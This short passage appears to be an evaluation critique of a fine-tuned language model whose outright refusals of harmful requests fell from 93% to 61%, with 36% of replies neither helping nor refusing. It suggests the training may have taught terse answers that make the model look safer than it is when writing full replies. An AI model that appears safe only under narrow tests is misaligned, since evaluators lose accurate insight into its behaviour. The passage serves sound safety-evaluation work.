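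After the training, the modified model refuses only 61% of harmful requests outright, down from 93%, and another 36% of its replies neither help nor refuse. The training may have taught it to answer everything with a short phrase such as "in the garage", and it could turn out to be less safe once it writes full replies again. The gain on belief passages may be real, but the developer should try other tests before calling it general. To learn anything about safety, the developer would have to repeat the harmful requests with instructions that get full replies from the modified model, and give the instruction-tuned model the same instructions for comparison.
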